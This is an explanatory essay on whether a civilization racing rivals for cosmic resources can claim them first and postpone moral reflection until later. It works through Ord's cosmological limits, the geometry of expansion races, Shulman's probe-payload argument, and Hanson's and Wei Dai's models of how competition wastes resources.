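# Whether moral reflection can be postponed until a race for resources is over

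## Expanding first and reflecting later: the idea and its assumptions

Deferred reflection is the proposal that a civilization with rivals should acquire resources first and work out later what to use them for. The idea belongs to the study of the very long-run future, where the resources are usually stars and galaxies. The same reasoning applies to people or AI systems competing for influence they have not yet decided how to use. Much of the debate has taken place in blog posts and their comments, among writers such as the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Wei Dai.

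In a simple example, two civilizations live a thousand light years apart, with nobody else in reach. Both have just learned to build self-replicating probes, spacecraft that land in a new star system, copy themselves using material there and send the copies onward. Neither can dislodge the other from a system it has settled, so they are in an expansion race, a competition in which whoever reaches unclaimed resources first keeps them. The frontier is the moving edge of the settled region, where resources can still be claimed. One civilization has already decided that it wants a monument to its founders in every system. Members of the other still disagree about what they want. Some would fill the stars with happy people, some would leave most stars alone, and many suspect that both views will seem foolish in ten thousand years.

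The undecided civilization has three options. It can reflect first and keep its probes at home until the argument is over. Proposals for a long reflection, a period in which a secure civilization settles moral questions before it takes irreversible steps such as settling space, recommend roughly this. But the civilization in the example is not secure. If both sides' probes travel at half the speed of light, the rival's will arrive in 2,000 years, and every year of waiting moves the eventual border. With v for the speed of the probes, T for the delay and D for the distance between the two homes, the late starter's share of the distant sky comes to

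share = ½ × (1 − vT/D).

Leaving at once secures half of the resources. Spending a thousand years on moral philosophy before leaving reduces that share to a quarter, and spending two thousand years reduces it to almost nothing.

Or it can fix its values now, by a vote or by decree, and build them into the probes. It then keeps its half, but if it chose the wrong values, it will use that half badly. The remaining option is to expand now and reflect later, by sending the probes at once with instructions to claim territory and leave open how to use it. This seems to combine the advantages of the other two options, but it needs the most assumptions.

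Moral reflection here means the thinking, arguing and learning by which people work out what they would want resources used for, including settling their disagreements and finding better ways to think. Competition means any activity aimed at gaining or keeping resources or influence that others also want, whether by building, fighting or persuading. Over a long race, values can go wrong through drift or lock-in. Value drift is a change in the values of an agent or its lineage that it would not have endorsed beforehand. Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so firmly fixed that later reflection cannot change them. The obvious way to protect against drift is to make values harder to change, but this moves a civilization towards lock-in, so a plan to postpone reflection has to guard against both.

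### Why the reachable universe is finite

Either civilization can win only a limited amount, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Ord (2021) works out the limits in *The Edges of Our Universe* using the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups (ours has 55 members), but the distances between groups grow. Cosmologists describe this growth with a scale factor a(t), which equals 1 today and will double about every 12 billion years in the far future.

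Now measure distance on a grid that stretches along with space, so that a faraway galaxy keeps roughly the same coordinate forever. On that grid light slows down. In each unit of time it covers c/a(t), where c is the speed of light, and a(t) keeps rising. The total distance that light leaving today can ever cover is the sum of all those shrinking steps:

reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

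If a(t) grew exactly as e^(Ht) from today onward, with H a constant rate of growth, the integral would equal c/H, which is about 17 billion light years for a doubling time of 12 billion years. The expansion is not yet purely exponential, so Ord, who includes the effect of matter, gets 16.5 billion light years. Nothing that leaves here now will ever get farther. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), only a universe whose expansion accelerates has one. If a(t) grew more slowly, say as t^(2/3), the integral would grow without limit and a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy.

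Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon, fewer than 5% of the ones we can currently observe. Probes averaging a tenth of light speed can reach only a tenth of the horizon's radius, and so a thousandth of its volume. At any constant speed, travellers get to half of the galaxies within their reach in 30 billion years and to 99% of them in 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, nothing can travel from one group of galaxies to another.

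On these figures, a small handicap in speed can add up over only a limited distance, so a civilization that carries some extra burden need not lose everything. The whole race would also take tens of billions of years, so anyone who promises to reflect once it is over is promising to reflect that far in the future. The alternative is to stop region by region as the frontier moves on, which allows reflection sooner but requires someone in each region to decide that the moment has come.

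The horizon depends on dark energy continuing to accelerate the universe's expansion, and the evidence that it will is unsettled. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a three-year map from DESI, a large galaxy survey, strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening. But the signal came from combining several datasets, and a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards the standard model. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) describes cosmologists who take the deviation from that model seriously and mentions a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse.

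A weakening of dark energy would not by itself remove the limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach. That depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that if w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is finite. Above −1/3 the limit disappears, but he doubts that a civilization would get an unlimited domain even then, because it would eventually run into others on every side. The available resources are therefore probably finite, though this is not yet certain.

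### What the probes carry, and who does the thinking

A civilization that sends out probes to claim resources before it knows what the resources are for can defer that question in two ways. It can postpone reflection altogether, with everybody working on the race and reflecting only once it is won. Or it can reflect during the race, with people deliberating at home while their probes compete, perhaps under the direction of AI systems. The second arrangement requires what Christiano calls decoupling, which means ensuring that the outcome of the deliberation does not depend on the competition around it. Postponement fails if people shaped by a long competition forget that they meant to stop. Reflection during the race fails if the deliberators are not kept safe and undisturbed, or if their conclusions do not reach probes that left long before.

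Whether expanding first defers moral reflection also depends on what the probes carry. A probe could carry a stored set of values, such as an instruction to build monuments once a region is secure. Or it could carry a commitment to find out what to value, such as an instruction to secure and hold the region, then either deliberate or wait for word from home. Only the second defers reflection, because a civilization that sends out stored values has already fixed them and has merely put off enjoying them. The two instructions might take up equally little memory, but showing that a probe can carry its founders' goals with almost no extra resources does not by itself show that it can carry their open questions as easily.

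A commitment to reflect later is also harder to keep than a list of goals. A list survives if its text is intact and its readers still understand it as the founders did. A commitment to reflect can fail even if its wording survives, because it needs someone to do the reflecting, a method, and some way to tell when the work is done. But reflection could correct the founders' mistakes, which a fixed list would preserve.

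Choosing a method of reflection is already partly a moral choice. This difficulty came up in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which discusses an AI system that gathers resources for a human user. Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects the user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences a person would have on reflection, including preferences about the short term. Another commenter, riceissa, replied that people would disagree with their earlier selves about many things after reflecting, since that is the point of reflection, so the present user may well end up unhappy. Christiano granted that any particular process of reflection could fail, for instance by producing a person who was selfish and opposed to what the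 present person values. A probe with orders to "find out what we should value" would have the same problem, with no founder nearby to consult.

### The argument in six premises

The case for deferral is that it does better than the other two options, so its premises do not have to hold perfectly. A civilization that loses a tenth of its territory because of a flaw in the plan may still end up much better off than one that stayed at home for two thousand years. But if any one premise fails badly enough, deferral is no longer the best option.

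1. Waiting would cost too much. The cost comes from the rivals and hardly at all from the expansion of space: for a civilization with no competitors, Ord calculates that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. If the premise is false, because the rivals are absent or will agree to wait, the civilization should reflect first. It would have no reason to take on the risks in the other five premises.

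2. Carrying a commitment to reflect costs almost nothing. The probes need the instruction itself, whatever it takes to interpret it, and some protection against corruption, and all of this must add so little mass and building time that the probes are hardly slower for it. Otherwise the race favours probes without the commitment. They arrive first, and most of the region goes to whoever never meant to reflect at all.

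3. Agents with undecided values compete as well as agents with fixed ones. This is a demanding case of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with other values can copy any strategy for gaining long-run influence with similar success. What the copier gains is flexible influence, Christiano's term for control over resources whose use can be decided later. If undecided agents compete worse, perhaps because they cannot tell which resources to prize or which risks to accept, they lose ground even with probes as light as anyone's, and fixing at least some values early starts to look sensible. Wei Dai noted in the same thread that winning a similar amount of influence is one claim and getting an acceptable outcome from it is another. The remaining premises have to cover that gap.

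4. The commitment survives many successors. A successor is any later agent to which an agent hands its resources, including its copies, its descendants, a redesigned version of itself and its AI systems. A race across billions of light years runs through an enormous number of them. Should the commitment decay on the way, the territory ends up with agents who see no reason to reflect, or who reflect and arrive somewhere the founders would have rejected. Ord counts drift of this kind among the dangers to any civilization on such a scale, though he leaves open whether the result would be better or worse than the original.

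5. The deliberation stays free of distortion by the competition. People who have spent ages winning a race may come to think well of whatever won it, and rivals have reasons to work on one another's opinions while the thinking is still going on. If this premise fails, the reflection takes place on schedule and with ample resources, and it gives the wrong answer. From the inside that would be hard to notice, because the people who reached the answer would sincerely believe it.

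6. The resources are released in the end, and the conclusions reach those who hold them. There has to be a time at which the holders can afford to stop competing, and by then the race must not have burned up what it was meant to secure. They also have to receive the conclusions and be willing to act on them, though they may be billions of light years from the people who did the thinking. If this fails, the civilization may know exactly what it ought to do with its galaxies and be unable to do it.

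## What it costs to reflect before expanding

How long a civilization can safely reflect before it sends out its first probe depends mainly on whether someone else is about to send one. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who popularized the long reflection, mostly had in mind a civilization without outside rivals, which loses very little by waiting.

### The long reflection and its revisions

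In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or some other permanent disaster is low and stays low. It then takes its time to work out what it wants, during the long reflection, and finally acts on the answer. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aim before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, but he does not insist that philosophers settle every question first.

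In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. On another occasion he suggested a million years. He compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career. For a civilization that may last billions of years, he said, tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes.

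In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks for "many centuries" of reflection before anyone spreads to the stars. During that time, people would debate and different societies would try out different ways of living. If people moved from one society to another, that would be some evidence that the second was better for them. He would also keep any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps through laws that limit each country's population. The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that these two ideas conflict. A country at its population limit admits nobody, however attractive it is, so migration stops providing evidence about the places where most people want to live. The post concludes that reflection should run alongside economic growth and space settlement, a position close to deferred reflection.

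MacAskill has since presented the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his term for any state of society from which humanity could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like. In *Viatopia*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, he compares reaching such a state to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a direction. The concept does not specify whether settlement has to wait.

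In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai proposes a different revision. He thinks the name "long reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think, when their real trouble is that they are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and unaware of how bad they are at it. Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. They may still disagree about the order of events. Ord's book puts existential security before the reflection, but Wei Dai expects security only once the correction is largely finished. If he is right, the waiting period is itself dangerous, because flawed people might lock in a mistake early on or declare the job done out of overconfidence.

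### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, doubts that any society could hold off irreversible change for so long. He argues that people's small choices tend to shift in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would mean controlling almost everything, rather than only a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or asteroid impacts. Hanson thinks an authority able to do this would deserve the name "world government", whereas Ord had hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough.

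Waiting would also change the people who wait. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as the proper one. If ending the reflection takes a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. He quotes Stocker's earlier critique, *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. People who defer reflection until the race is over may instead get used to racing.

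In the comments on Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), some readers thought Hanson underrated how much people like things to stay as they are, since most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly. Another suggested that a long reflection could permit changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. Someone, apparently Hanson himself, replied that whether a change counts as reversible depends on how much one would sacrifice to reverse it. If any sacrifice is acceptable, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible.

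The case for delay is clearer for probe launches than for most changes, though. No later probe of the same speed can catch an earlier one, and a recall signal works only if the probe still responds to it. A rule against launches would leave people free to change nearly everything else, and Hanson grants that a society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. One commenter in Schubert's thread thought that nobody could hold back technology that people badly want for themselves, such as a treatment for ageing, but that delay might work for expensive technology that brings its owners no clear benefit. Probes that bring benefits only after thousands of years could fit that description. So Hanson's objection is strong against a long freeze on social change and weaker against a ban on launches. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban on everyone able to build a probe, and it would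 not stop a rival in another star system.

### The cost without a rival

With no rival, the unavoidable loss comes from the expansion of space. Ord's estimate of one part in five billion per year follows from the size of the reachable region, whose radius of 16.5 billion light years currently shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

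3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Each year of delay would put about three galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers whether this loss should push humanity towards a "grand strategy of haste". He rejects the idea because he cares about the proportion of galaxies lost rather than the number.

Christiano, discussing space settlement with a commenter on one of his posts, guessed that a year's delay costs about a billionth of total value. He showed no calculation. His guess is five times Ord's figure, which makes little difference at this scale:

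| Delay | Loss on Christiano's guess | Loss on Ord's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Christiano estimated value and Ord counted galaxies, and the two measures are equivalent only if twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. If one galaxy put to good use is nearly as good as a billion, delay loses even less. Either way, MacAskill's longest proposal, a million years, would lose at most about a thousandth of what is at stake. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves what the civilization does in each galaxy by one part in five billion. The loss becomes serious only for delays approaching a billion years, which would put roughly a fifth of the galaxies out of reach.

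A disaster at home could mean a far greater loss than the receding galaxies. The forum post *What is existential security* explains that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain in the end if the risk never falls. Suppose a civilization confined to one planet runs a one-in-a-million risk of destroying itself each year. Over 10,000 years this adds up to about 1%, which is 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost over the same period on Ord's figure. A commenter in Schubert's thread worried that, if most dangers are local, a species that stays in one place to reflect is more exposed than one that has spread out. Delay is therefore a small loss only for a civilization that has already made itself very safe, as Ord's strategy requires.

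### The cost with a rival

In a 2018 interview, Lucas Perry asked MacAskill whether a million years of philosophy was likely given race dynamics. MacAskill suggested dividing the universe among the roughly ten billion people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. (On Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would get two.) Such an agreement would remove the penalty for waiting only if everyone able to claim a galaxy had joined it.

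Without an agreement, the formula given earlier for the late starter's share applies, and it follows from geometry. Let the early civilization, A, start at time zero, and the late one, B, start T years afterwards from a home D light years away. Both send probes at speed v, measured in light years per year. Take a star at distance a from A's home and b from B's. A's probe arrives at time a/v and B's at time T + b/v, so B gets the star only if

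a − b > vT.

B reaches a star first only if the star is closer to B's home than to A's by more than vT, the distance A's probes travel before B launches. If T is zero, the border is a flat plane halfway between the two homes. As T grows, the border bends around B's home. No star can be closer to B than to A by more than D, the distance between the homes. Once vT reaches D, B gets nothing, because A's probes have arrived at B's home by the time B launches.

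For a very distant star, only the direction matters. If θ is the angle between the star's direction and the line running from A's home through B's, a − b is very nearly D cos θ. B therefore wins the directions in which cos θ is greater than vT/D, which form a round cap on the sky centred on the point directly away from A. The area of a cap on a sphere is proportional to its height, so the cap takes up ½ × (1 − vT/D) of the whole sky.

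When the homes are 10 light years apart and probes travel at nearly the speed of light, B gets about 45% of the distant stars after a delay of one year, 25% after five years (a cone extending 60 degrees from its axis), and none after ten. In this example, B loses a tenth of the half it could have had for each year it delays, which is about 500 million times the yearly loss that Ord calculates for a civilization on its own.

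B loses less by waiting when its rival is farther away. If the rival lives a million light years away, a delay of 10,000 years reduces B's share only from 50% to 49.5%. MacAskill's shorter proposal would therefore barely reduce B's share against that rival, but it would be ruinous against one a thousand light years away.

T is how much later B starts than A, which may differ from how long B reflects. If both reflect for a thousand years, T stays the same and B loses nothing to A. Civilizations that arose independently would rarely be ready to expand at about the same time. Suppose two of them, a thousand light years apart, each learn to build probes at a random moment within the same billion years. The chance that these moments fall within a thousand years of each other is about two in a million. In nearly all other cases, one side has taken everything before the other starts, so another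 century of reflection wouldn't change the outcome.

If B delays a year, it then loses about a billionth of the contested region, averaged over all possible starting times. The distance between the homes doesn't change this average, because close races are rarer between nearby strangers but the one that delays loses more in them. This rough calculation covers only one stranger, but the loss is as small as Christiano's guess. The possibility that strangers exist somewhere is therefore a weak reason to hurry, though a rival known to be nearly ready is a strong one.

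### What the calculation ignores

The formula treats space as static. Cosmic expansion slows both sides' probes in the same way, so it hardly affects the result if the two homes are close together compared with the distance the probes can eventually travel. Expansion does limit the resources that either side can ever reach. For homes billions of light years apart, the formula no longer works, and some pairs of civilizations would never meet.

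Over long distances, a difference in speed matters much more than a delay. If A's probes travel at half the speed of light and B launches probes 1% faster a thousand years later, B's probes catch up after roughly 50,000 light years and arrive first everywhere beyond that. This is a short distance compared with the gaps between groups of galaxies. A civilization could therefore gain by waiting if the delay gave it better engines. But A can also launch faster probes later, and a civilization that spends its delay on ethics is not especially likely to end up with the better engines.

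Random variation in arrival times also reduces the penalty for launching late. A commenter in the exchange with Christiano suggested that if journeys take thousands of years, arrival times may also vary by thousands of years, so a civilization that launches a few decades late might lose little. If the gap between two arrivals at a distant system varies by about a thousand years for reasons unrelated to the launch dates, a ten-year delay changes the winner in fewer than one contest in a hundred, even between neighbours ten light years apart. How much this helps the late starter depends on the early contests, because whoever wins the nearest systems can use them as bases for the next ones.

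Rivals within one solar system are the extreme case. Light takes at most about 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and every distant star is almost equally far from both. In a race between the two planets at nearly light speed, a side that launches half an hour late therefore gets nothing under the formula, because its rival reaches every star first. A real race would be less abrupt, since nobody could build enough probes in half an hour to aim one at every star. But rivals who share a solar system also share a history and much of their technology, so they are likely to be ready at nearly the same time, which rivals from different systems almost never are. Their closeness does let them watch each other, bargain, or sabotage a launch.

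A commenter on Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) suggested that a rush to launch probes could put those who want to reflect more at a disadvantage, and called this an important case of less reflective or less cautious agents having a competitive edge. The strategy-stealing assumption would then fail, because people who insist on reflecting before launch cannot copy a rival who launches today. The main attraction of deferral is that people who reflect afterwards can launch as early as the rival. The commenter also suggested that a rush could make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere, for instance against vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that a small group might set off and that could destroy everything.

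### Thinking faster than probes can be built

Reflecting before launch might still be possible if the thinking went fast enough. Minds running on computers, whether AI systems or digital copies of people, could fit a great deal of thought into a short time. To get through MacAskill's 10,000 years in one calendar year, they would have to think 10,000 times as fast as people do. Against a rival 10 light years away who is ready to launch, the late starter would still lose a tenth of its half by waiting that year. It would lose nothing if the thinking could finish while the probes were being built.

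When a commenter asked how people could deliberate together once spaceships had carried some of them out of contact, Christiano replied that an "absurdly long subjective time" would pass before anyone left the solar system, giving our descendants plenty of opportunity to bargain. The commenter accepted this for deliberation at computer speed but asked about biological humans. Christiano agreed that they deliberate so slowly that they would have to do it late. He had been imagining ten years or more for it, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

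His best single guess, which he did not think very likely, was that agreements reached at high speed would protect slow deliberators from a large competitive loss, and that people would then decide what to do with their shares over years or decades. His optimism also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If fast minds speed up the design of probes as much as they speed up philosophy, the launch will come sooner too. Only the physical steps, such as mining, building and fuelling, would still give the thinkers extra time.

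It is also unclear whether fast thinking can replace the slow kind. In one of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to "figure out what's right" and act on the answer. He wanted them to supply arguments while people kept the final judgement, or gave it up only gradually. This keeps biological humans in the process, which limits its speed. Watching how people fare in different societies takes generations, unless those people are digital too. Wei Dai has hope for the long correction because he thinks humanity has, somewhat mysteriously, become better at these questions over a very long time, and he wants to preserve the conditions in which that happened. If nobody knows why it worked, we can't be sure that a version running 10,000 times as fast would work too. In the discussion of his post, Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed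 to come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

If thinking cannot be made fast enough, a civilization has to compare the territory it would lose by waiting with the value it would lose by postponing reflection. Let q be the fraction of the value of well-considered use that survives postponement, so that q is 1 if deferral works perfectly and 0 if it fails completely. Assume that reflection at home would go well, which Hanson doubts, and that value is proportional to territory. Expanding first is then the better choice if

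q > 1 − vT/D.

For the civilizations a thousand light years apart, with probes that travel at half the speed of light and philosophy that takes a thousand years, q has to be more than one half. For a civilization alone in its part of the universe, the loss of galaxies replaces vT/D, and q has to be more than 99.9998% if reflection takes 10,000 years. For rivals in one solar system who cannot agree to wait, almost any q above zero is enough.

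## Whether a race leaves room for other values

Expanding before settling moral questions is worthwhile only if probes that leave those questions open can keep up with probes built purely to spread. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a civilization could give its probes nearly any long-term purpose with almost no disadvantage in the race.

He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as they can, and they create little happiness, or more misery than happiness. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. If the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and wasted none of it, the result could be half as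 good as a universe run by the Eudaimonians alone.

Shulman thinks a nearly even split is likely, because the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts while the race lasts. They travel at nearly top speed until they reach the farthest galaxies, and only then start creating happy people. Until then, their only handicap is the extra load on their probes.

### How much an instruction weighs

A probe has to navigate, land, mine, and build the factories and launchers for the next generation of probes. Shulman supposes that it needs an AI system to manage this, star charts, and a huge technical library, which together take up perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to turn to welfare when the race ends might add one part in a billion to that total. Even if the probe carried only one exabyte, the instructions could fill a gigabyte, enough for about a thousand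 long novels.

The data store is also small compared with the probe's engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. If these weigh a thousand times as much as the data store, the instructions add a trillionth to the total mass. Shulman guesses that they might slow the journey by about the same fraction. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts and, at nearly the speed of light, arrive less than four days after them.

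If anything, this overstates the effect of the extra mass. For a fixed launch energy, adding a small fraction δ to a probe's mass lowers its speed by a fraction δ/(γ(γ + 1)), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 87% of light speed, γ is about 2, so adding 1% to the mass lowers the speed by only about 0.17%.

Since all these figures are guesses, it helps to know how wrong they could be. Let ε be the fraction by which the slower side's speed falls short. At a distance R from home its probes trail by εR, which has the same effect as giving the rival a head start of that length. The slower side's share of the sky at that distance is therefore

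share = ½ × (1 − εR/D),

where D is again the distance between the two homes. With homes 10 light years apart and a penalty of one in a trillion, the Eudaimonians lose a thousandth of their half at 10 billion light years. The penalty would have to be about 600 times larger before they lost the outermost reachable galaxies altogether.

Shulman adds that chance would outweigh such a small difference. Stars are unevenly spaced, and meteorites or supernovae will delay some probes. The Locusts still have an advantage, but a four-day lead will decide very few contests.

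### Why the universe has to be finite

If R had no limit, even this tiny penalty would leave the slower Eudaimonians with a vanishing fraction of the universe. Their share falls to zero at a distance of D/ε, here 10 trillion light years, because beyond that the faster probes arrive first in every direction. The Eudaimonians would still keep an enormous region of space. A smaller penalty would enlarge that region, but it would remain finite.

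In the actual universe, the race ends at the event horizon, 16.5 billion light years away. The table shows how far the slower side gets before the faster one surrounds it.

| Speed penalty | Rival 10 light years away | Rival 1 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion light years | A billion billion light years |
| One in a million | 10 million light years | 1 trillion light years |
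| 1% | 1,000 light years | 100 million light years |

Where the figure is far above 16.5 billion, the penalty hardly matters. A 1% penalty is ruinous in both columns, so Shulman's argument requires a very small load as well as a finite universe. It also requires that the instructions survive all the copying on the way.

### Fixed goals and later orders

In Shulman's argument, a probe can carry either fixed criteria or an order to obey further instructions that travel behind the frontier. Moral reflection can be postponed only if the probes carry the order to obey or can do the reflecting themselves.

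An order to obey later instructions takes less storage than a description of good lives, but it works only if somebody survives to send the instructions, the message gets through, and the probe can tell a real instruction from a forged one. The sender can sign the message digitally with a secret key, and the probe needs to store only the matching public key, a few kilobytes long, to check the signature. The probe doesn't need a receiver until it has landed and claimed its system. None of this would slow the frontier noticeably, so Shulman's arithmetic still holds.

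This is hard to make reliable because a signature scheme would have to withstand rivals who may have billions of years and whole galaxies of computers to break it. Anyone who stole the secret key could command every system that accepts it, whereas a rival facing probes with fixed goals would have to corrupt or conquer them one region at a time. The founders must also decide what a probe should do if no instructions ever come. It could wait forever and leave its resources idle, or it could fall back on stored goals, but the founders would have to choose those goals before launch, when they had wanted to postpone that choice.

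Probes that deliberate for themselves don't need to communicate with home, but they may need to carry more data. Suppose the records and programs for deliberating well take up an extra thousandth of the data store, and the data store is a thousandth of the probe's mass. The probe then becomes a millionth heavier. On Shulman's rough assumption that this makes it a millionth slower, a civilization whose rival lives 10 light years away would get no resources beyond 10 million light years. If the rival lived a million light years away, the civilization would lose less than 2% of the half it would otherwise get, even at the horizon.

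The AI system that runs the probe might be able to deliberate without extra equipment, which would solve the problem. Otherwise the civilization could transmit the extra material after the probe lands, but it would again need a channel it trusts. Fixed goals are therefore almost certainly a small enough load for the probe to carry. A commitment to reflect is an equally small load only if the founders trust either the channel or the AI system already on board.

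### Burning the cosmic commons

Even if the payload weighs nothing, the race may use up the resources it was meant to secure. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlers who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more "seeds". He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed oasis and that colonies have different values and act independently. After enough generations, the settlers at the front are the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever most settlers originally wanted. He makes the same point in *The Great Filter*, where others come to outnumber those who travel too slowly or linger too long.

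At a stable leading edge, one seed from each oasis survives, on average, to found a new colony. Suppose instead that each oasis launches a million seeds and a thousand succeed. Some settlers could then leave earlier or aim farther, lose more seeds, and still increase their numbers while pulling ahead. Others would have to do the same or fall behind. This continues until only one seed in a million survives and the settlers have converted all the growth an oasis can support into speed. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush to catch up rather than stay to build lasting civilizations.

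Hanson compares a race to colonize space to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks standing. His settlers seek resources that support fast growth and skip slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. He suggests that such a wave of settlers could have passed our solar system long ago and left the nearby stars looking unused.

A slower civilization with other values could therefore live on what the first wave leaves behind. Hanson says that neglecting such later waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the speed of the first, would reach about half as much volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), so a civilization that loses every race for new territory might still end up with a great deal.

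Shulman has a different reply. He agrees that Locusts left behind the frontier would go to extremes. They might take apart solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up, or clusters of galaxies to make telescopes that briefly help the frontier move a trillionth faster. Early on, the Eudaimonians would copy any such measure that made a noticeable difference, because using up one system then could win them many more. But as space fills up, there is less left to win, so they would have no reason to use up the last systems they reach.

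Eudaimonians would claim most of their territory late, because the inner half of the radius contains only an eighth of the volume. If they burned every galaxy in the inner half and none beyond it, they would keep seven eighths of what they claimed.

A commenter on Shulman's post, apparently Hanson, accepted that a patient civilization could win a large share this way, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Wei Dai had raised a related possibility in 1998, that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions and not in their interiors. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, though he thought someone would need to build a model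 to find out.

### How much speed waste can buy

Nothing can travel faster than light, so extra energy buys less and less speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, supposes that a civilization turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest, converted perfectly into energy, to launch them. Their speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²).

Using half of the resources for energy gets probes to 87% of light speed, and using nine tenths gets them to 99.5%. The second option makes the probes 15% faster but leaves only a fifth as many. Above about 99% of light speed, no amount of fuel can add another 1%. In practice, dust and radiation may limit probes to lower speeds.

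On Sandberg's assumptions, the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than a million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. He concludes that powering the fastest feasible expansion would use up only a tiny part of the territory it gains.

Rivals whose probes have already reached the speed limit are an exception. They can still send more probes, each of which gives them another chance to claim the same star. Doing so can consume any amount of resources, and each side gains largely by reducing the other's chance.

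In an online discussion, a commenter who was apparently Toby Ord said he used to think Hanson was probably right about the waste, but had lowered his confidence to about 30% after looking into it for some time. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources a race would destroy, and are compatible with less than a millionth. He also thought probes could reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which would give selection very few generations in which to favour Locusts. He was less sure about travel between galaxies, and he considered the arguments on both sides weak.

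### Waste that both sides would rather avoid

Wei Dai, who thinks the danger is greater, gave a toy model of such a contest in the same discussion, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Two players each own half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy by using up what they own. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b),

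which is what A has left of the first galaxy plus its share of the second. When B spends b, A gains from spending a little more as long as b/(a + b)² is greater than 1. The two sides reach equilibrium when each spends 0.25. Each has then burned half of its property and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had spent almost nothing, they would have divided the second galaxy in the same way and finished with nearly a whole galaxy each.

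Both players would welcome a binding agreement to spend less. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour. But the agreement need not be equal. Wei Dai argues that a player who can credibly threaten to destroy everything will get better terms than a cautious or altruistic one, even if nobody carries out the threat.

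### Rivals who don't mind the waste

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith described competitors who would have no interest in an agreement to hold back. Agents with locust-like values care about growth and consumption for their own sake. When they arrive at a new galaxy, they might burn it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a civilization that only wanted to make paperclips would hate to do this, because it would lose the material for its paperclips, so it would gladly promise to hold back if its rivals did the same. Locust-like agents have no reason to make that promise, because they want to consume the galaxy anyway.

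Wei Dai's model gives a different result if B becomes a Locust that cares only about its share of the second galaxy. The Locust spends everything it has. A's best response is to spend about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 in total. An agreement to save resources on both sides would not benefit the Locust. A could still offer it territory in exchange for calling off the contest, but A would have to offer at least the 71% that the Locust expects to win anyway, and the Locust would then burn that too.

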